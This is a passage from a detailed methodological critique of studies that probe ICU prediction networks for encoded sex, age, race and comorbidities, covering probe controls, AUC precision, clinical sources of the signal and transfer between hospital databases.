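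In ICU data, patients with several stays, hospital units and hours of the stay all recur. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, shows how to adapt the method to such structure. It probes states at different positions in a chain of reasoning and uses two controls. One gives all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels within each position. The equivalent ICU controls would give every stay in a unit the same random label, and shuffle the real sex labels only among stays in the same unit. If the probe can predict the random unit labels, it can recognise units. If it does much better with the real sex labels than with the shuffled ones, it must be distinguishing men from women within units, rather than just recognising units that admit more men. Giving each patient a fixed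 random label would test whether the probe recognises individuals, which matters if one person's stays fall on both sides of the split.

Control tasks can mislead too, because random labels do not guarantee that the representation is irrelevant to the task. If the representation identifies each word, a probe can use it to look up the word's arbitrary label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This suggested that it was the least selective probe in the study, but another test in the same study suggested the opposite.

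Liao and Voldman's two-layer probe can probably combine features in ways that no weighted sum can. If a purely linear probe also reached about 0.85 for sex, the hidden layer would contain something close to a ready-made score for sex, which the network's final layer could use directly because it is also a weighted sum. If the linear probe reached only 0.65, a good part of the two-layer probe's performance would come from how it combines the features.

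The effect of using a nonlinear probe instead of a linear one varies between networks. Averaged over the seven networks that Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim tested, the benefit of pretraining was about the same with linear classifiers (2.3 points) as with nonlinear ones (2.8 points), but some networks benefited more with linear classifiers and others with nonlinear ones. In the ballistocardiogram study, replacing the linear probe with a small transformer cut the error in age from 3.80 to 3.34 years. In *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026), researchers altered the features of medical image models to hide age from linear classifiers. Linear probes then did no better than guessing, but a small nonlinear network could still distinguish people aged 60 and over from younger people, with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.80.

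**A probe on the predicted risk alone.** The mortality network outputs one probability of death per patient. A researcher can test how well this number distinguishes men from women, or older from younger patients, and compare the result with the hidden layer's. If the AUC for sex were 0.52 from the risk, compared with 0.851 from the hidden layer, almost none of the information about sex would be visible in the output. The AUC for age would probably be higher because older patients die more often. That would not be evidence of misuse, since the true outcomes are also related to age. Conditional leakage is a separate measure of the information a representation contains beyond what the true outcome reveals.

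*Shortcut or Overlap?* makes this kind of comparison for models that detect glaucoma in photographs of the eye. In one dataset, a linear probe on the main layer of RETFound, a network pretrained on retinal images, distinguished the sexes with an AUC of 0.731 and explained about 65% of the variation in age. Most of this information about age was missing from the glaucoma score, which alone separated healthy people aged 60 or over from younger healthy people with an AUC of only 0.581.

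### How precise the AUCs are

The smallest gaps between probe and control are about 0.005, so how to interpret them depends on the margin of error. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how far the printed intervals are from plausible ones.

The Hanley–McNeil formula, a standard approximation from 1982, estimates the sampling variance of an AUC, *A*, from the number of positive cases *n*₁ and negative cases *n*₀:

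variance = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀)

where *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*).

For the sex control, *A* is 0.857, which makes *A*² 0.734, *Q*₁ 0.750 and *Q*₂ 0.791. The printed 95% interval is 0.854 to 0.860, or ±0.003, which implies a standard error of 0.00153. With 43.4% women, the formula gives that precision only with about 67,000 independent stays if women are the positive class, or about 58,000 if men are, but the whole general cohort has 38,766. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because even ±0.0035 would require at least 42,000 stays. For a fifth of the cohort, the share that Liao and Voldman held out in their software paper, the formula gives ±0.009 or slightly less.

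Other intervals in the same study look much more reasonable. The mortality LSTM has an AUC of 0.881 for its clinical task, with an interval of about ±0.019. If 9.2% of patients died, the same formula gives a believable test set size of roughly 6,000 stays. Yet the probes were evaluated on the same test set as the clinical predictions.

One possible cause, though it doesn't fit the printed interval well, is that they counted each hour of a stay as a separate case. Hours from the same stay are not independent, so this would make the intervals too narrow. But every stay lasted at least 24 hours, so a fifth of the cohort would supply at least 186,000 hourly rows, and the formula would then give ±0.002 or less, which is narrower than the printed interval.

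The printed widths also hardly change with the number of patients. For sex, the intervals for the sepsis networks are as narrow as those for the general cohort, which is twice as large. When Liao and Voldman applied the general-cohort SOFA LSTM and its probe to all of eICU, which has about 16 times as many stays as a fifth of MIMIC-IV, the interval for sex grew from about ±0.0035 to ±0.0045. By the formula, it should have shrunk to about a third of its size. The intervals may come from a resampling procedure that always drew around 50,000 cases, however many patients there were. That would produce widths like these in both databases, but it is only a guess from the arithmetic. Liao and Voldman do not explain in the paper how they computed the intervals. In the software paper they resampled the test set 1,000 times, which should give about ±0.009 here if they resampled whole stays. Their code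 is public, so it should be possible to check which method they used.

The gap of 0.006 between the mortality transformer and the control for sex could easily be zero, given a margin of ±0.009. Comparing the two intervals can't settle this, because chance differences between patients affect both classifiers if they are scored on the same people. The right method is a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test patients and recomputes the gap each time. Berger and colleagues recommend it for comparing ECG models, and found that 43% of the papers they surveyed in that field gave no confidence intervals for their main results. The resampling should draw patients rather than stays, because some people have several stays in MIMIC-IV. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) also resamples by patient when estimating differences in error rates between groups on chest X-rays.

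Some of the larger gaps probably exceed sampling error. For race, the probe's AUC on the SOFA LSTM trained on the general cohort is 0.044 below the control. If each AUC was computed on a fifth of the 29,655 stays by Black and White patients, its margin of error would be between ±0.013 and ±0.021, depending on which group is the positive class, so the gap is at least twice the margin. That network probably lost some of the information about race or stored it in a form that the probe could not use.

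## What in the record gives away sex, age, race and illness

The raw-series controls show that the 108 hourly variables contain the signal, but not which ones carry it. Liao and Voldman left that question out of scope and did not run the direct test, which would have been to remove groups of variables and see how far the AUCs fell. Other clinical data suggest four sources: the patient's body chemistry, the devices that measure it, the treatments staff give and the tests they order.

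The nine networks received only part of the ICU record. In the table, "yes" means that Liao and Voldman name the variable in the main text of the 2024 study or of their earlier paper on the METRE software. "Very probably" means that they don't name it there, but that a set of 92 routine laboratory results and vital signs would very likely include it.

| Clue | What it could reveal | Among the 108? |
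|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | Sex, age, renal disease | Yes |
| Blood pressure | Age | Yes |
| Continuous dialysis | Renal disease | Yes |
| Haemoglobin | Sex | Very probably |
| Bilirubin | Liver disease | Very probably |
| Pulse-oximeter reading | Race, through skin colour | Very probably |
| Volume of each ventilator breath | Sex and height | Unclear |
| Flags for measured or filled-in values | Illness, hospital habits | Apparently not |

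### Body chemistry

Healthy men have about 1.5 grams more haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, per decilitre of blood than healthy women. The difference narrows in old age, and illness and bleeding lower the level in both sexes during intensive care. *Predicting Extubation Failure in Intensive Care* (2024), a study of patients coming off ventilators, reports an average of 9.58 grams per decilitre and a standard deviation of 1.63. The usual threshold for anaemia is 13 in men and 12 in women, so most of these patients were anaemic whatever their sex.

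By a rough calculation, haemoglobin alone would distinguish men from women with an AUC of about 0.77 if the difference between the sexes were as large in ICU patients as in healthy people, and about 0.59 if it were only 0.5 grams. This assumes that haemoglobin values follow bell curves of equal width in men and women. Both AUCs are well below the 0.857 that the raw-series control reached for sex.

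Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that the kidneys clear from the blood. Men have more muscle on average, so their creatinine is usually higher than that of women with equally good kidneys. CKD-EPI 2021, the equation US laboratories now use to estimate kidney function, corrects for this. At age 65, a creatinine of 1.2 milligrams per decilitre gives an estimated filtration rate of 67 for a man and 50 for a woman. A woman would need a creatinine of about 0.94 to get the same estimate as the man. In the extubation study, creatinine had a standard deviation of 1.30, five times that 0.26 gap, because some patients' kidneys were failing, so a single creatinine value is very weak evidence of a patient's sex.

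A classifier can infer sex by combining many weak clues, even if no single variable reveals it. If 25 independent measurements each separated men from women with an AUC of 0.58, the best weighted sum of them would reach about 0.84. ICU measurements are far from independent, so reaching 0.84 would take more than 25, but the table has 108 columns, each covering at least 24 hours.

Age can probably be inferred in much the same way. Arteries stiffen with age, so systolic pressure (the peak at each heartbeat) tends to rise, while diastolic pressure (the low point between beats) tends to fall after about 60. The gap between the two widens, and the table includes both. Kidney function also declines, but creatinine alone is an ambiguous sign of this because older people lose muscle and so produce less creatinine. Urea, another waste product, depends less on muscle, so the two together should reveal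 more about age than either alone. In the ICU, acute kidney failure and drugs that raise blood pressure make these signs of age less reliable.

### Labels that come from the same blood tests

Renal disease and severe liver disease have the highest AUCs in the study's main table, probably because the classifier receives much of the evidence that doctors used to diagnose them. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease largely from creatinine, coders turn the diagnosis into a billing code, and researchers turn the code into a label. The classifier then receives the patient's creatinine for every hour of the stay, along with a column that shows when the patient was on continuous dialysis. The same goes for liver disease and bilirubin, a yellow pigment that builds up when the liver fails.

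The SOFA task adds to this overlap because the score's liver component depends on bilirubin and its kidney component on creatinine and urine output. In *Sepsis Prediction with Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2022), software recalculates the score every hour, so preserving these values should help a network forecast it. But the mortality networks reveal severe liver disease just as well, which suggests that the label's overlap with the input matters more than its overlap with the task.

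A high AUC for renal disease is weaker evidence of hidden information than the same AUC for sex would be, because kidney tests in the record already reveal kidney disease. By contrast, the control AUC for diabetes was only 0.831. Glucose is a routine ICU measurement, but acute stress raises it in people without diabetes and insulin lowers it in people with the disease.

There is also some doubt about whether the illness labels are static. Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, predicted deaths in MIMIC-IV from the first 48 hours of data and excluded diagnosis codes from the inputs. The codes have no timestamps, and coders typically assign them at discharge, so nobody can verify that a diagnosis was known at hour 48. Liao and Voldman use the codes as labels rather than inputs, so this problem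 doesn't affect their mortality results. It does make the labels' meaning less clear, since a code may describe something that happened during the stay that the network is analysing.

For some comorbidities labelled from discharge codes, a probe may be detecting the current emergency rather than the patient's history. Coding schemes based on the Charlson index usually count both new and old heart attacks as "myocardial infarction", and a new stroke as "cerebrovascular disease". Their codes for severe liver disease include complications, such as confusion caused by liver failure, that can begin in the ICU. Renal disease should be less affected, because these schemes normally leave out the separate codes for sudden kidney injury. Sex, age and race avoid this problem because they don't depend on discharge codes.

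Many MIMIC-IV patients have more than one hospital stay, so as a check, a researcher could label a patient as having heart failure only if coders had recorded it during an earlier stay, then rerun the probes. As a second check, the researcher could remove creatinine, urea, urine output and dialysis from the table and retrain the raw-series control for renal disease. If its AUC stayed near 0.92, the rest of the record would contain far more information about the kidneys than expected.

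### Treatments and ventilator settings

Staff sometimes decide on a treatment using the very facts that the researchers withheld from the network. The volume of air that a ventilator delivers with each breath, called the tidal volume, is the clearest case. Large breaths can injure the lungs, so clinicians scale the volume to the patient's predicted body weight, which stands in for lung size. The standard formula uses only height and sex:

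- men: 50 + 0.91 × (height in cm − 152.4) kilograms
- women: 45.5 + 0.91 × (height in cm − 152.4) kilograms

One patient in PhysioNet's *eICU Collaborative Research Database Demo 2.0*, a small public sample of eICU, had a ventilator set to 450 millilitres, which staff charted as 7.0443 millilitres per kilogram of ideal body weight. Dividing the first number by the second gives an ideal body weight of 63.9 kilograms. By the formula, that corresponds to a man about 168 cm tall or a woman about 173 cm tall. Women of 173 cm are much less common than men of 168 cm, so these two values shift the odds towards a man.

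Across a whole ICU, the volume of each breath could differ considerably between men and women. At 7 millilitres per kilogram, a man of 175 cm would receive about 494 millilitres per breath and a woman of 162 cm about 380, a difference of 114. *Visualizing the dynamic mechanical power and time burden of mechanical ventilation patients* reports a median of 460 among 6,251 ventilated MIMIC-IV patients, with the middle half between 404 and 518, also a range of 114. The median hardly changed with the severity of the lung problem, from 455 in the patients whose lungs took up oxygen best to 457 in those whose lungs took it up worst. Much of the variation between patients therefore probably comes from body size, and hence partly from sex.

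It is unclear whether Liao and Voldman's networks could use tidal volume as a clue to sex. Their papers don't mention it, though they do mention ventilation, a yes-or-no column, and the pressure that a ventilator maintains between breaths. If tidal volume was not among the 108 variables, the networks had to infer sex from other variables.

The 16 treatment columns reveal less than a full treatment record would. They cover ventilation, drugs that raise blood pressure, fluid infusions, dialysis, three kinds of transfusion and antibiotics, but not doses, which staff often calculate from body weight. The columns still indicate illness, most obviously through dialysis.

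Treatment columns also reflect local practice. In their software paper, Liao and Voldman trained models on eICU to predict acute respiratory failure, which they defined by ventilator use, and tested them on data from Boston. The AUC fell by as much as 0.322. They suspected that the drop came from differences in local practice and in how completely staff entered the data, and they found that the proportion of patients receiving the 16 treatments differed between the databases. If two hospitals treat similar patients differently and also admit different mixes of people, the treatments can help identify the hospital, which in turn can help predict race or age. MIMIC-IV comes from one hospital, which removes most of this problem, though differences between its units could have the same effect on a smaller scale.

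### Which tests staff order

Nurses chart heart rate for everybody, but the decision to order a blood test reflects what the staff suspect. In the extubation study, heart rate was recorded about 25 times as often as creatinine and 66 times as often as total bilirubin, which fell below the researchers' threshold for keeping a variable.

If doctors order bilirubin mainly when they suspect a liver problem, the presence of a result is a clue to liver disease. Troponin-T, the marker of heart damage, is measured even less often in Liao and Voldman's Boston data. Results are 131 hours apart on average and stays last 70 hours on average, which works out to about one result for every two stays. For many patients, every value in the troponin column must be filled in.

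The 2024 study probably left out METRE's flags for measured values, because its 108 variables equal the 92 measurements plus the 16 treatments. A network might still be able to tell which values were measured, because a filled-in value can be recognisable, for example if exactly the same number repeats for 12 hours. How much it can learn from this depends on how the software fills the gaps. However, an hourly table shows one number per hour whether a nurse checks a pulse every five minutes or once an hour.

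Nobody has measured how much test ordering contributes to these networks' encoding of the 18 attributes. The closest evidence is on race and vital signs, where the contribution was small.

### Race from four vital signs

Velichkovska and colleagues did the most to separate the routes. From eICU they took adults who survived the first 24 hours, had a recorded race or ethnicity and had at least two measurements of heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. This left 10,763 of the 200,859 admissions. Of those 10,763, 85% were for White patients, 10% for Black patients and 5% for Hispanic patients. They then matched patients by age, sex, admission diagnosis and APACHE IV score, which measures illness severity. The main comparison includes 844 Black and 844 White patients.

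The models received summaries of each vital sign over the first day, such as its mean, minimum, maximum and variance. The best result for Black against White patients was an AUC of 0.74, from a tuned version of XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The AUC was also 0.74 for Hispanic against Black patients (222 in each group). For Hispanic against White patients (392 in each), it was 0.67 and varied more between test runs.

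The researchers found that oxygen saturation from a pulse oximeter influenced the predictions most. A pulse oximeter estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying by shining light through a fingertip, and skin pigment affects the reading. Measuring oxygen directly in blood drawn from an artery avoids this problem, so the researchers trained separate models on each kind of measurement.

| Information given to the model (Black and White patients) | AUC, tuned XGBoost | AUC, logistic regression |
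|---|---|---|
| All four vital signs | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Pulse-oximeter oxygen* | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Arterial oxygen* | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Both oxygen measurements* | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Arm-cuff blood pressure* | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Arterial-line blood pressure* | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Invasive measurements only | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| How often staff took the measurements | 0.57 | 0.55 |

*Plus heart rate and breathing rate.

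The gap between 0.72 and 0.60 is good evidence that the device itself provides information about race. The medians support this. Arterial oxygen was almost the same in Black (97.6%) and White (97.4%) patients, but the oximeter showed 99% and 98%, about 1.4 points above the arterial value in Black patients and 0.6 points above it in White patients. A model given both measurements did no better than one given the oximeter readings alone, perhaps because the day-long summaries don't pair readings from the same moment and so are too coarse to capture this discrepancy.

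Cuff and arterial-line blood pressures gave nearly the same AUC. The researchers had suspected that the two might differ because cuffs are less accurate on large arms.

The table's 0.61 for logistic regression with all the vital signs looks wrong, or at least needs an explanation. Logistic regression reached 0.73 with just three of those signs: the oximeter reading, heart rate and breathing rate. A model can give useless variables a weight of zero, so adding variables shouldn't lower its score by 0.12. It may have overfitted or failed to converge. Tuned XGBoost doesn't show this drop, so the main result stands, but the 0.61 is a poor guide to how well a simple model can do.

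The researchers conclude that measurement frequency has no significant influence, which may be slightly too strong. With 844 patients in each group, chance alone would rarely move an AUC more than 0.03 from 0.5, so 0.57 is probably a real but weak signal. As they point out, staff take vital signs so routinely that the frequency can differ little between patients. The timing of blood tests, which they did not examine, could reveal more.

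They also repeated the analysis among Black and White patients who shared an illness. The best AUC was about 0.71 for sepsis and acute kidney failure and 0.72 for chronic kidney disease. Among patients with heart failure, the tuned model did no better than guessing, at 0.50, and the best of the four models reached only 0.57. The best result was also weaker among patients with high blood pressure, at 0.62, although the researchers treat heart failure as the only exception. Heart failure doesn't change skin colour, so the oximeter readings should still have helped. The simplest explanation may be that there were too few patients, but the result is a reason not to assume that vital signs reveal race equally well in every group.

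### What matching rules out

The researchers matched Black and White patients on age, sex, reason for admission and severity score, so large differences in these cannot explain the AUC of 0.74. Matched patients could still differ in age by up to five years, and the median age was 59 among Black patients and 63 among White patients. This gap might partly explain the Black patients' slightly higher diastolic pressure (66 against 63). But age does not explain the AUC, which rose to 0.78 when the researchers required identical ages, leaving 1,064 patients.

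Differences between hospitals could also explain the result. eICU covers 208 hospitals, and the matching did not account for them. Hospitals differ in the people they serve, the brands of oximeter they buy and the way they chart, so a model could recognise a type of hospital and infer race from that. Matching within hospitals would test this, but would make the sample even smaller.

The same severity score may also correspond to different levels of illness in different groups. If the score underestimates how ill Black patients are, matching on it pairs sicker Black patients with healthier White ones, and their vital signs will differ for that reason. The researchers raise this possibility and also that of selection bias. No patient in the final sample had missing data, so everyone apparently had an arterial line, which staff insert mainly in sicker patients. If staff use different criteria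 for different groups, the sample will contain differences that don't exist among ICU patients in general. Either problem could help explain the 0.64 that remained when the model received only invasive measurements.

Liao and Voldman's raw-series control reached 0.833 for race, well above 0.74. It used 108 variables instead of four vital signs. It also compared Black and White patients without matching them, so the classifier could use any difference in age, sex or illness between the groups. Their study cannot show how much of the extra 0.09 comes from the added variables and how much from the lack of matching.

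### A caution from heart ultrasound

The study of heart ultrasound videos, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, shows how much such differences can affect a model's predictions. The researchers trained networks to distinguish White from non-White patients and varied the proportion of men in each group. With equal proportions, the AUC was 0.57. It rose to about 0.84, the same as for predicting sex, as they moved towards a dataset in which every White patient was a man and every other patient a woman. Imbalances in age had the same effect. The networks could predict race by detecting sex or age, but only if the test patients had the same imbalance as the training patients. In the reverse experiment, changing the racial mix barely affected the prediction of sex or age.

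Illness can also serve as a shortcut for predicting race. A simple model given only a list of each patient's diagnoses separated White from non-White patients with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as the networks did from the videos at the same hospital. Chronic kidney disease appeared in 41% of the records of Black patients and 25% of those of White patients. It is easy to detect from an ICU table, so a classifier trained to predict race could use it as a clue. Kidney disease alone would help only a little, since at those rates even knowing exactly who has it would give an AUC of only 0.58. But diabetes, high blood pressure and heart failure were also more common among the Black patients, and several such clues together could matter.

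The experiment shows what a confounder can do in an extreme dataset, but the sex difference in the hospital's own records was small: 58.5% of White and 54.1% of Black patients were men. Sex alone would distinguish the two groups with an AUC of only 0.52, and balancing the sexes lowered the network's AUC only from 0.59 to 0.57. Sex therefore explains little of the original result, and most of the case for confounding depends on illnesses and other differences that the researchers did not balance.

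They also argue that race prediction did not carry over well between hospitals. A network trained at Stanford identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.74 there and 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. For Asian patients the AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.66, and for White patients from 0.71 to 0.63. But the AUC for sex also fell, from 0.93 to 0.85, and that drop doesn't mean heart scans contain no information about sex. A stronger objection is that the Stanford network did better on the Cedars-Sinai videos than a network trained at Cedars-Sinai on the same view of the heart, which reached only 0.60 for Black patients. This may be because Stanford had videos from over three times as many patients. Some of what its network learned was therefore useful at both hospitals. That could still be a confounder, because an illness that is more common among Black patients in one Californian hospital may well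 be more common among them in another.

A classifier can probably infer race from ICU data both directly, through the effect of skin pigment on oximeter readings, and indirectly, through age, illness and place of care. How much each route contributes will depend on the patients. Liao and Voldman could estimate this for Boston by matching their Black and White patients on age, sex and diagnoses, then training the race control with and without the oximeter column.

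## Tests in other hospitals, datasets and model types

Liao and Voldman trained all nine base models and every probe on patients from one Boston hospital. The probes could have learned some patterns specific to that hospital, such as the charting habits of a unit that admits more men. To check, they ran the networks and probes unchanged on eICU patients.

### Boston's probes on eICU patients

The 63 AUCs range from 0.654 to 0.894 in eICU, compared with 0.765 to 0.941 in Boston. Fifty-five are lower in eICU, and the eight that are higher are all for diabetes. The table gives averages.

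| Attribute | General-cohort networks (six), Boston | Same networks, eICU | Sepsis networks (three), Boston | Same networks, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.837 | 0.718 | 0.827 | 0.659 |
| Age | 0.861 | 0.769 | 0.850 | 0.728 |
| Race | 0.802 | 0.753 | 0.775 | 0.720 |
| Heart failure | 0.814 | 0.753 | 0.800 | 0.690 |
| Diabetes | 0.803 | 0.849 | 0.774 | 0.782 |
| Renal disease | 0.910 | 0.824 | 0.894 | 0.797 |
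| Severe liver disease | 0.935 | 0.887 | 0.919 | 0.849 |

Scores for predicting sex fell the most. The sepsis LSTM had the largest drop, from 0.826 to 0.654, and kept less than half of its margin over chance. The general-cohort networks kept about two-thirds of theirs.

Race transferred better, which is surprising because it seems the attribute most likely to depend on local circumstances. Differences between hospitals could have contributed to the 0.74 that Velichkovska and colleagues got within eICU, but a probe trained in a single hospital cannot learn those differences. The average of 0.753 must therefore come mostly from something Boston and the eICU hospitals share, such as the effect of skin pigment on pulse oximeters or differences in illness between the groups.

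The pattern may arise because some attributes are inferred from more clues than others. Severe liver disease shows up mainly in bilirubin and a few related tests, which mean much the same in every hospital. Sex probably has to be inferred from many weak clues. If each clue shifts a little in a new hospital, because of a different laboratory method or more filled-in values, a weighted sum fitted to the Boston data loses much of its accuracy. Renal disease doesn't fit this explanation well, because detecting it depends heavily on creatinine, yet its score fell almost as much as the score for age.

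The sepsis networks did worse than the others on every attribute. The likelier cause is the narrower range of patients in their training data. If Liao and Voldman applied these networks to all eICU patients, most of those patients would have been unlike anyone in the training data. The smaller size of the training set is a poor explanation, because the mortality networks were probably trained on about as many stays and lost no more performance than the SOFA networks trained on the general cohort.

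AUC can fall even if the hidden layer still encodes the attribute. The network may encode sex slightly differently among eICU patients, which would make the Boston probe less accurate. Training a new probe on the same frozen networks' eICU activations would show how much this matters. Until someone does, the eICU figures are best read as a minimum for how well the attribute can be decoded.

The transformer also has a small advantage in eICU. It has the highest AUC in 17 of the 21 comparisons and ties in one more, and its average lead over the LSTM is again about 0.01. A lead that small could have been noise in the Boston data alone, but that is less likely when it recurs in a second database.

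### Training on eICU and testing in Boston

Liao and Voldman also ran the experiment in reverse, training the networks and probes on eICU. The AUCs were about the same on held-out eICU patients (0.697 to 0.878) and on the whole of MIMIC-IV (0.692 to 0.884), which was collected in Boston.

The attributes seem harder to predict from the hidden layers in eICU, whether the networks were trained on eICU or Boston data. Training on eICU raised the lowest score there from 0.654 to 0.697, but the highest score was no better than that of the Boston networks. Much of the drop from Boston to eICU is therefore probably due to the eICU data rather than the Boston networks.

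Second, local training does help in Boston. On MIMIC-IV, the best AUC is 0.941 for a network trained on that dataset and 0.884 for one trained on eICU, and the worst AUCs are 0.765 and 0.692 respectively. Training on Boston patients therefore adds perhaps 0.06 or 0.07 to a typical AUC there. Some of that gain could be an artefact of, for example, a ward's charting habits, and some could be legitimate, because a network has to learn how one laboratory's values relate to the patient. These ranges are only a rough guide, as the attributes with the best and worst AUCs need not be the same for both networks.

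The average AUC for sex was 0.72 across many unrelated hospitals, so artefacts specific to Boston cannot account for the main finding.

### Why diabetes became easier to predict

The diabetes AUC for the mortality transformer rose from 0.814 to 0.870 in the new database. The transformer had not been trained on that database, so the increase must come from differences in the patients or the labels.

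Differences in the labels are the more likely explanation. Boston's billing codes can include diabetes that played little part in the stay, whereas eICU's labels come from lists of active problems. A patient with dangerously high blood sugar is more likely to get the label in eICU than one with mild, well-controlled diabetes, and is also much easier to recognise from glucose readings.

The confidence intervals give some support to this. For the mortality transformer, the interval for sex is nearly as narrow in eICU as in Boston, but the one for diabetes widens from about ±0.0045 to ±0.008. A higher AUC normally narrows an interval, so the widening suggests that positive cases are scarce. If both intervals come from the same total number of cases, the Hanley–McNeil formula implies that eICU has roughly a quarter as many labelled diabetics as Boston. The interval for severe liver disease widens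 even more, to over three times its width in Boston.

Missing labels can also lower an AUC. Suppose a probe distinguishes patients with and without heart failure with an AUC of 0.90, but one in ten of the patients labelled "no" has it. The probe scores these mislabelled patients about the same as those labelled "yes", so its AUC for separating the two groups is about 0.5. The measured AUC is then 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.86, although the probe is as good as before. Missing labels may explain part of the fall for heart failure and renal disease.

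Sex, age and recorded race don't depend on diagnosis lists, so they are cleaner tests of transfer. The large drop for sex therefore probably means that the Boston probes really do predict sex less well in other hospitals.

### Five architectures and a single linear layer

Thakur, Zhu and colleagues at Oxford found much the same with different networks in *Data encoding for healthcare data democratization and information leakage prevention* (2024). They were developing a way to scramble patient data before sharing it, and needed to know how much information about patients could be recovered from an ordinary clinical network.

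They used three datasets:

- **MIMIC-III**, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV from the same Boston hospital, with 21,156 stays and 60 features per hour
- **PhysioNet 2012**, a public competition dataset, with 8,000 stays and 44 features
- **eICU**, with 122,588 stays and 284 features

The networks predicted death in hospital from 48 hours of data on the first two datasets, and acute respiratory failure from 12 hours of data on eICU. The group trained five architectures on each dataset: an LSTM, two kinds of convolutional network, a transformer and a vision transformer (a design borrowed from image recognition). They repeated each experiment five times.

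The probe was a single linear layer on the network's penultimate layer. This is a stricter test than Liao and Voldman's two-layer probe, because a linear probe succeeds only if a weighted sum of the penultimate layer's activations predicts the attribute.

Thakur and colleagues could predict sex from every architecture on every dataset. They present these results as plots, but the scores can be roughly estimated from how much they fell when the data was scrambled. In eICU, scrambling reduced the score for sex by as much as 31% on average. If the score is an AUC, and was no worse than guessing (0.5) after scrambling, the original score must have been at least 0.5/0.69, or about 0.72. The same reasoning gives at least 0.70 for PhysioNet and 0.65 for MIMIC-III.

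A probe on eICU data also predicted whether each patient was recorded as Asian, African-American, Hispanic or Caucasian, whereas Liao and Voldman compared only Black and White patients. But if patients from the same hospital appeared in both the training and the test data, the probe could have inferred ethnicity from signs of which hospital treated the patient, which the Boston-trained probes could not do.

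It would also help to know whether the inputs included body size. Common versions of these public datasets include weight and sometimes height, and either would make sex much easier to infer than from laboratory results alone.

### Illnesses that barely affect survival

In the most useful result from Thakur and colleagues, a single linear layer predicted 25 acute and chronic disorders from the MIMIC-III mortality networks, with an average AUC of about 0.7. Networks trained specifically to predict those disorders did about equally well. They serve the same purpose as a raw-series control, and by that comparison the mortality networks retain a large share of the information about these disorders. But an average of 0.7 is modest, so a better dedicated network might have outperformed the linear layer.

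The group then used odds ratios to measure how strongly each disorder was related to death. An odds ratio of 1 means patients with the disorder have the same odds of dying as those without it. Most acute disorders, such as shock, had ratios well above 1, while most chronic ones, including chronic renal disease and disorders of blood fats, had ratios close to 1. The probe predicted both kinds with average AUCs above 0.7.

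Some of the illnesses that could be read from the mortality network had almost no relation to death, judging by these odds ratios. This suggests that the network does not encode chronic illnesses only because they make death more likely. It fits better with the idea that much of the information in the record passes through the network.

A third possibility is that the mortality network encodes chronic renal disease as a side effect of preserving information about creatinine. Chronic renal disease and acute renal failure both raise creatinine, and acute renal failure is strongly associated with death, so training a network to predict mortality would favor preserving that information. Comparison with an untrained network would have helped test this too, because an untrained network has not been optimized to preserve any particular variable.

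### A study that reported no signal for sex

*Can We Generate Portable Representations for Clinical Time Series Data Using LLMs?* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict all of this. The study aimed to produce patient representations that work in more than one hospital. In its method, Record2Vec, a large language model writes a short summary of 48 hours of ICU data. A second model turns the summary into a list of numbers for ordinary classifiers to use.

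They tested it on MIMIC-IV, the Swiss database HiRID, and PPICU, a private dataset from another hospital system. They compared it with plain hourly grids and two time-series networks. The networks were TSDE, which they trained on each hospital's data to fill in hidden values, and TimesFM, a general forecasting model they used unchanged.

To check privacy, they tried to predict sex and age from each representation. They write that the sex classifiers "all degenerate to predicting a single class on held-out data" and conclude that none of the representations contains much information about sex. That would include the hourly grids, which are similar to what Liao and Voldman used for their raw-series control.

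The study's tables are inconsistent with this. An appendix lists AUCs on MIMIC-IV for four kinds of classifier, averaged over repeated runs.

| Representation | LSTM | Simple feed-forward network | PatchTSMixer | TimeMixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly grid, gaps filled with the mean | 0.545 | 0.684 | 0.741 | 0.761 |
| Hourly grid, gaps interpolated | 0.520 | 0.695 | 0.730 | 0.600 |
| TSDE | 0.773 | 0.811 | 0.812 | 0.804 |
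| TimesFM | 0.529 | 0.532 | 0.532 | 0.536 |
| Summary by Gemini, plain prompt | 0.613 | 0.623 | 0.624 | 0.608 |

Most of these AUCs are well above the 0.5 that a classifier would score by giving everyone the same answer, and TSDE's 0.812 is not far below the 0.857 of Liao and Voldman's control. Results are similar in HiRID, where the best AUC is 0.810, and in PPICU, where it is 0.836.

Ji and colleagues' summary table also lists a "Gender AUROC" for each representation, but these figures make more sense as accuracy, the share of patients classified correctly. TimesFM's figure for MIMIC-IV is 0.566, and 56.6% of Liao and Voldman's MIMIC-IV patients were men, so a classifier that labelled every patient male would have about that accuracy. TSDE's figure is 0.734, almost exactly the accuracy expected from an AUC of 0.812 if the scores follow bell curves. The two tables therefore support each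 other, and the sentence in the text looks wrong.

### The choice of classifier

How well sex can be predicted from the hourly grids can depend heavily on the classifier. In PPICU, the LSTM learned nothing from the mean-filled grids, with an AUC of 0.500 in every run, while the simple feed-forward network reached 0.763 on the same grids. With the LSTM alone, the measurements would have appeared to contain no information about the patient's sex.

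The evidence that the classifier was at fault is about as strong as it could be here, because only the classifier changed. It also shows why a failed probe, unlike a successful one, proves little about whether the information is present, since the probe may have trained badly.

By contrast, all four classifiers failed on TimesFM, probably because the group ran it on each variable separately and then averaged the results across all the variables. After averaging, a classifier can no longer distinguish haemoglobin values from sodium values. TimesFM was also worse than TSDE at predicting death in MIMIC-IV, with an AUC of 0.791 against 0.915, so it lost clinical information as well as sex.

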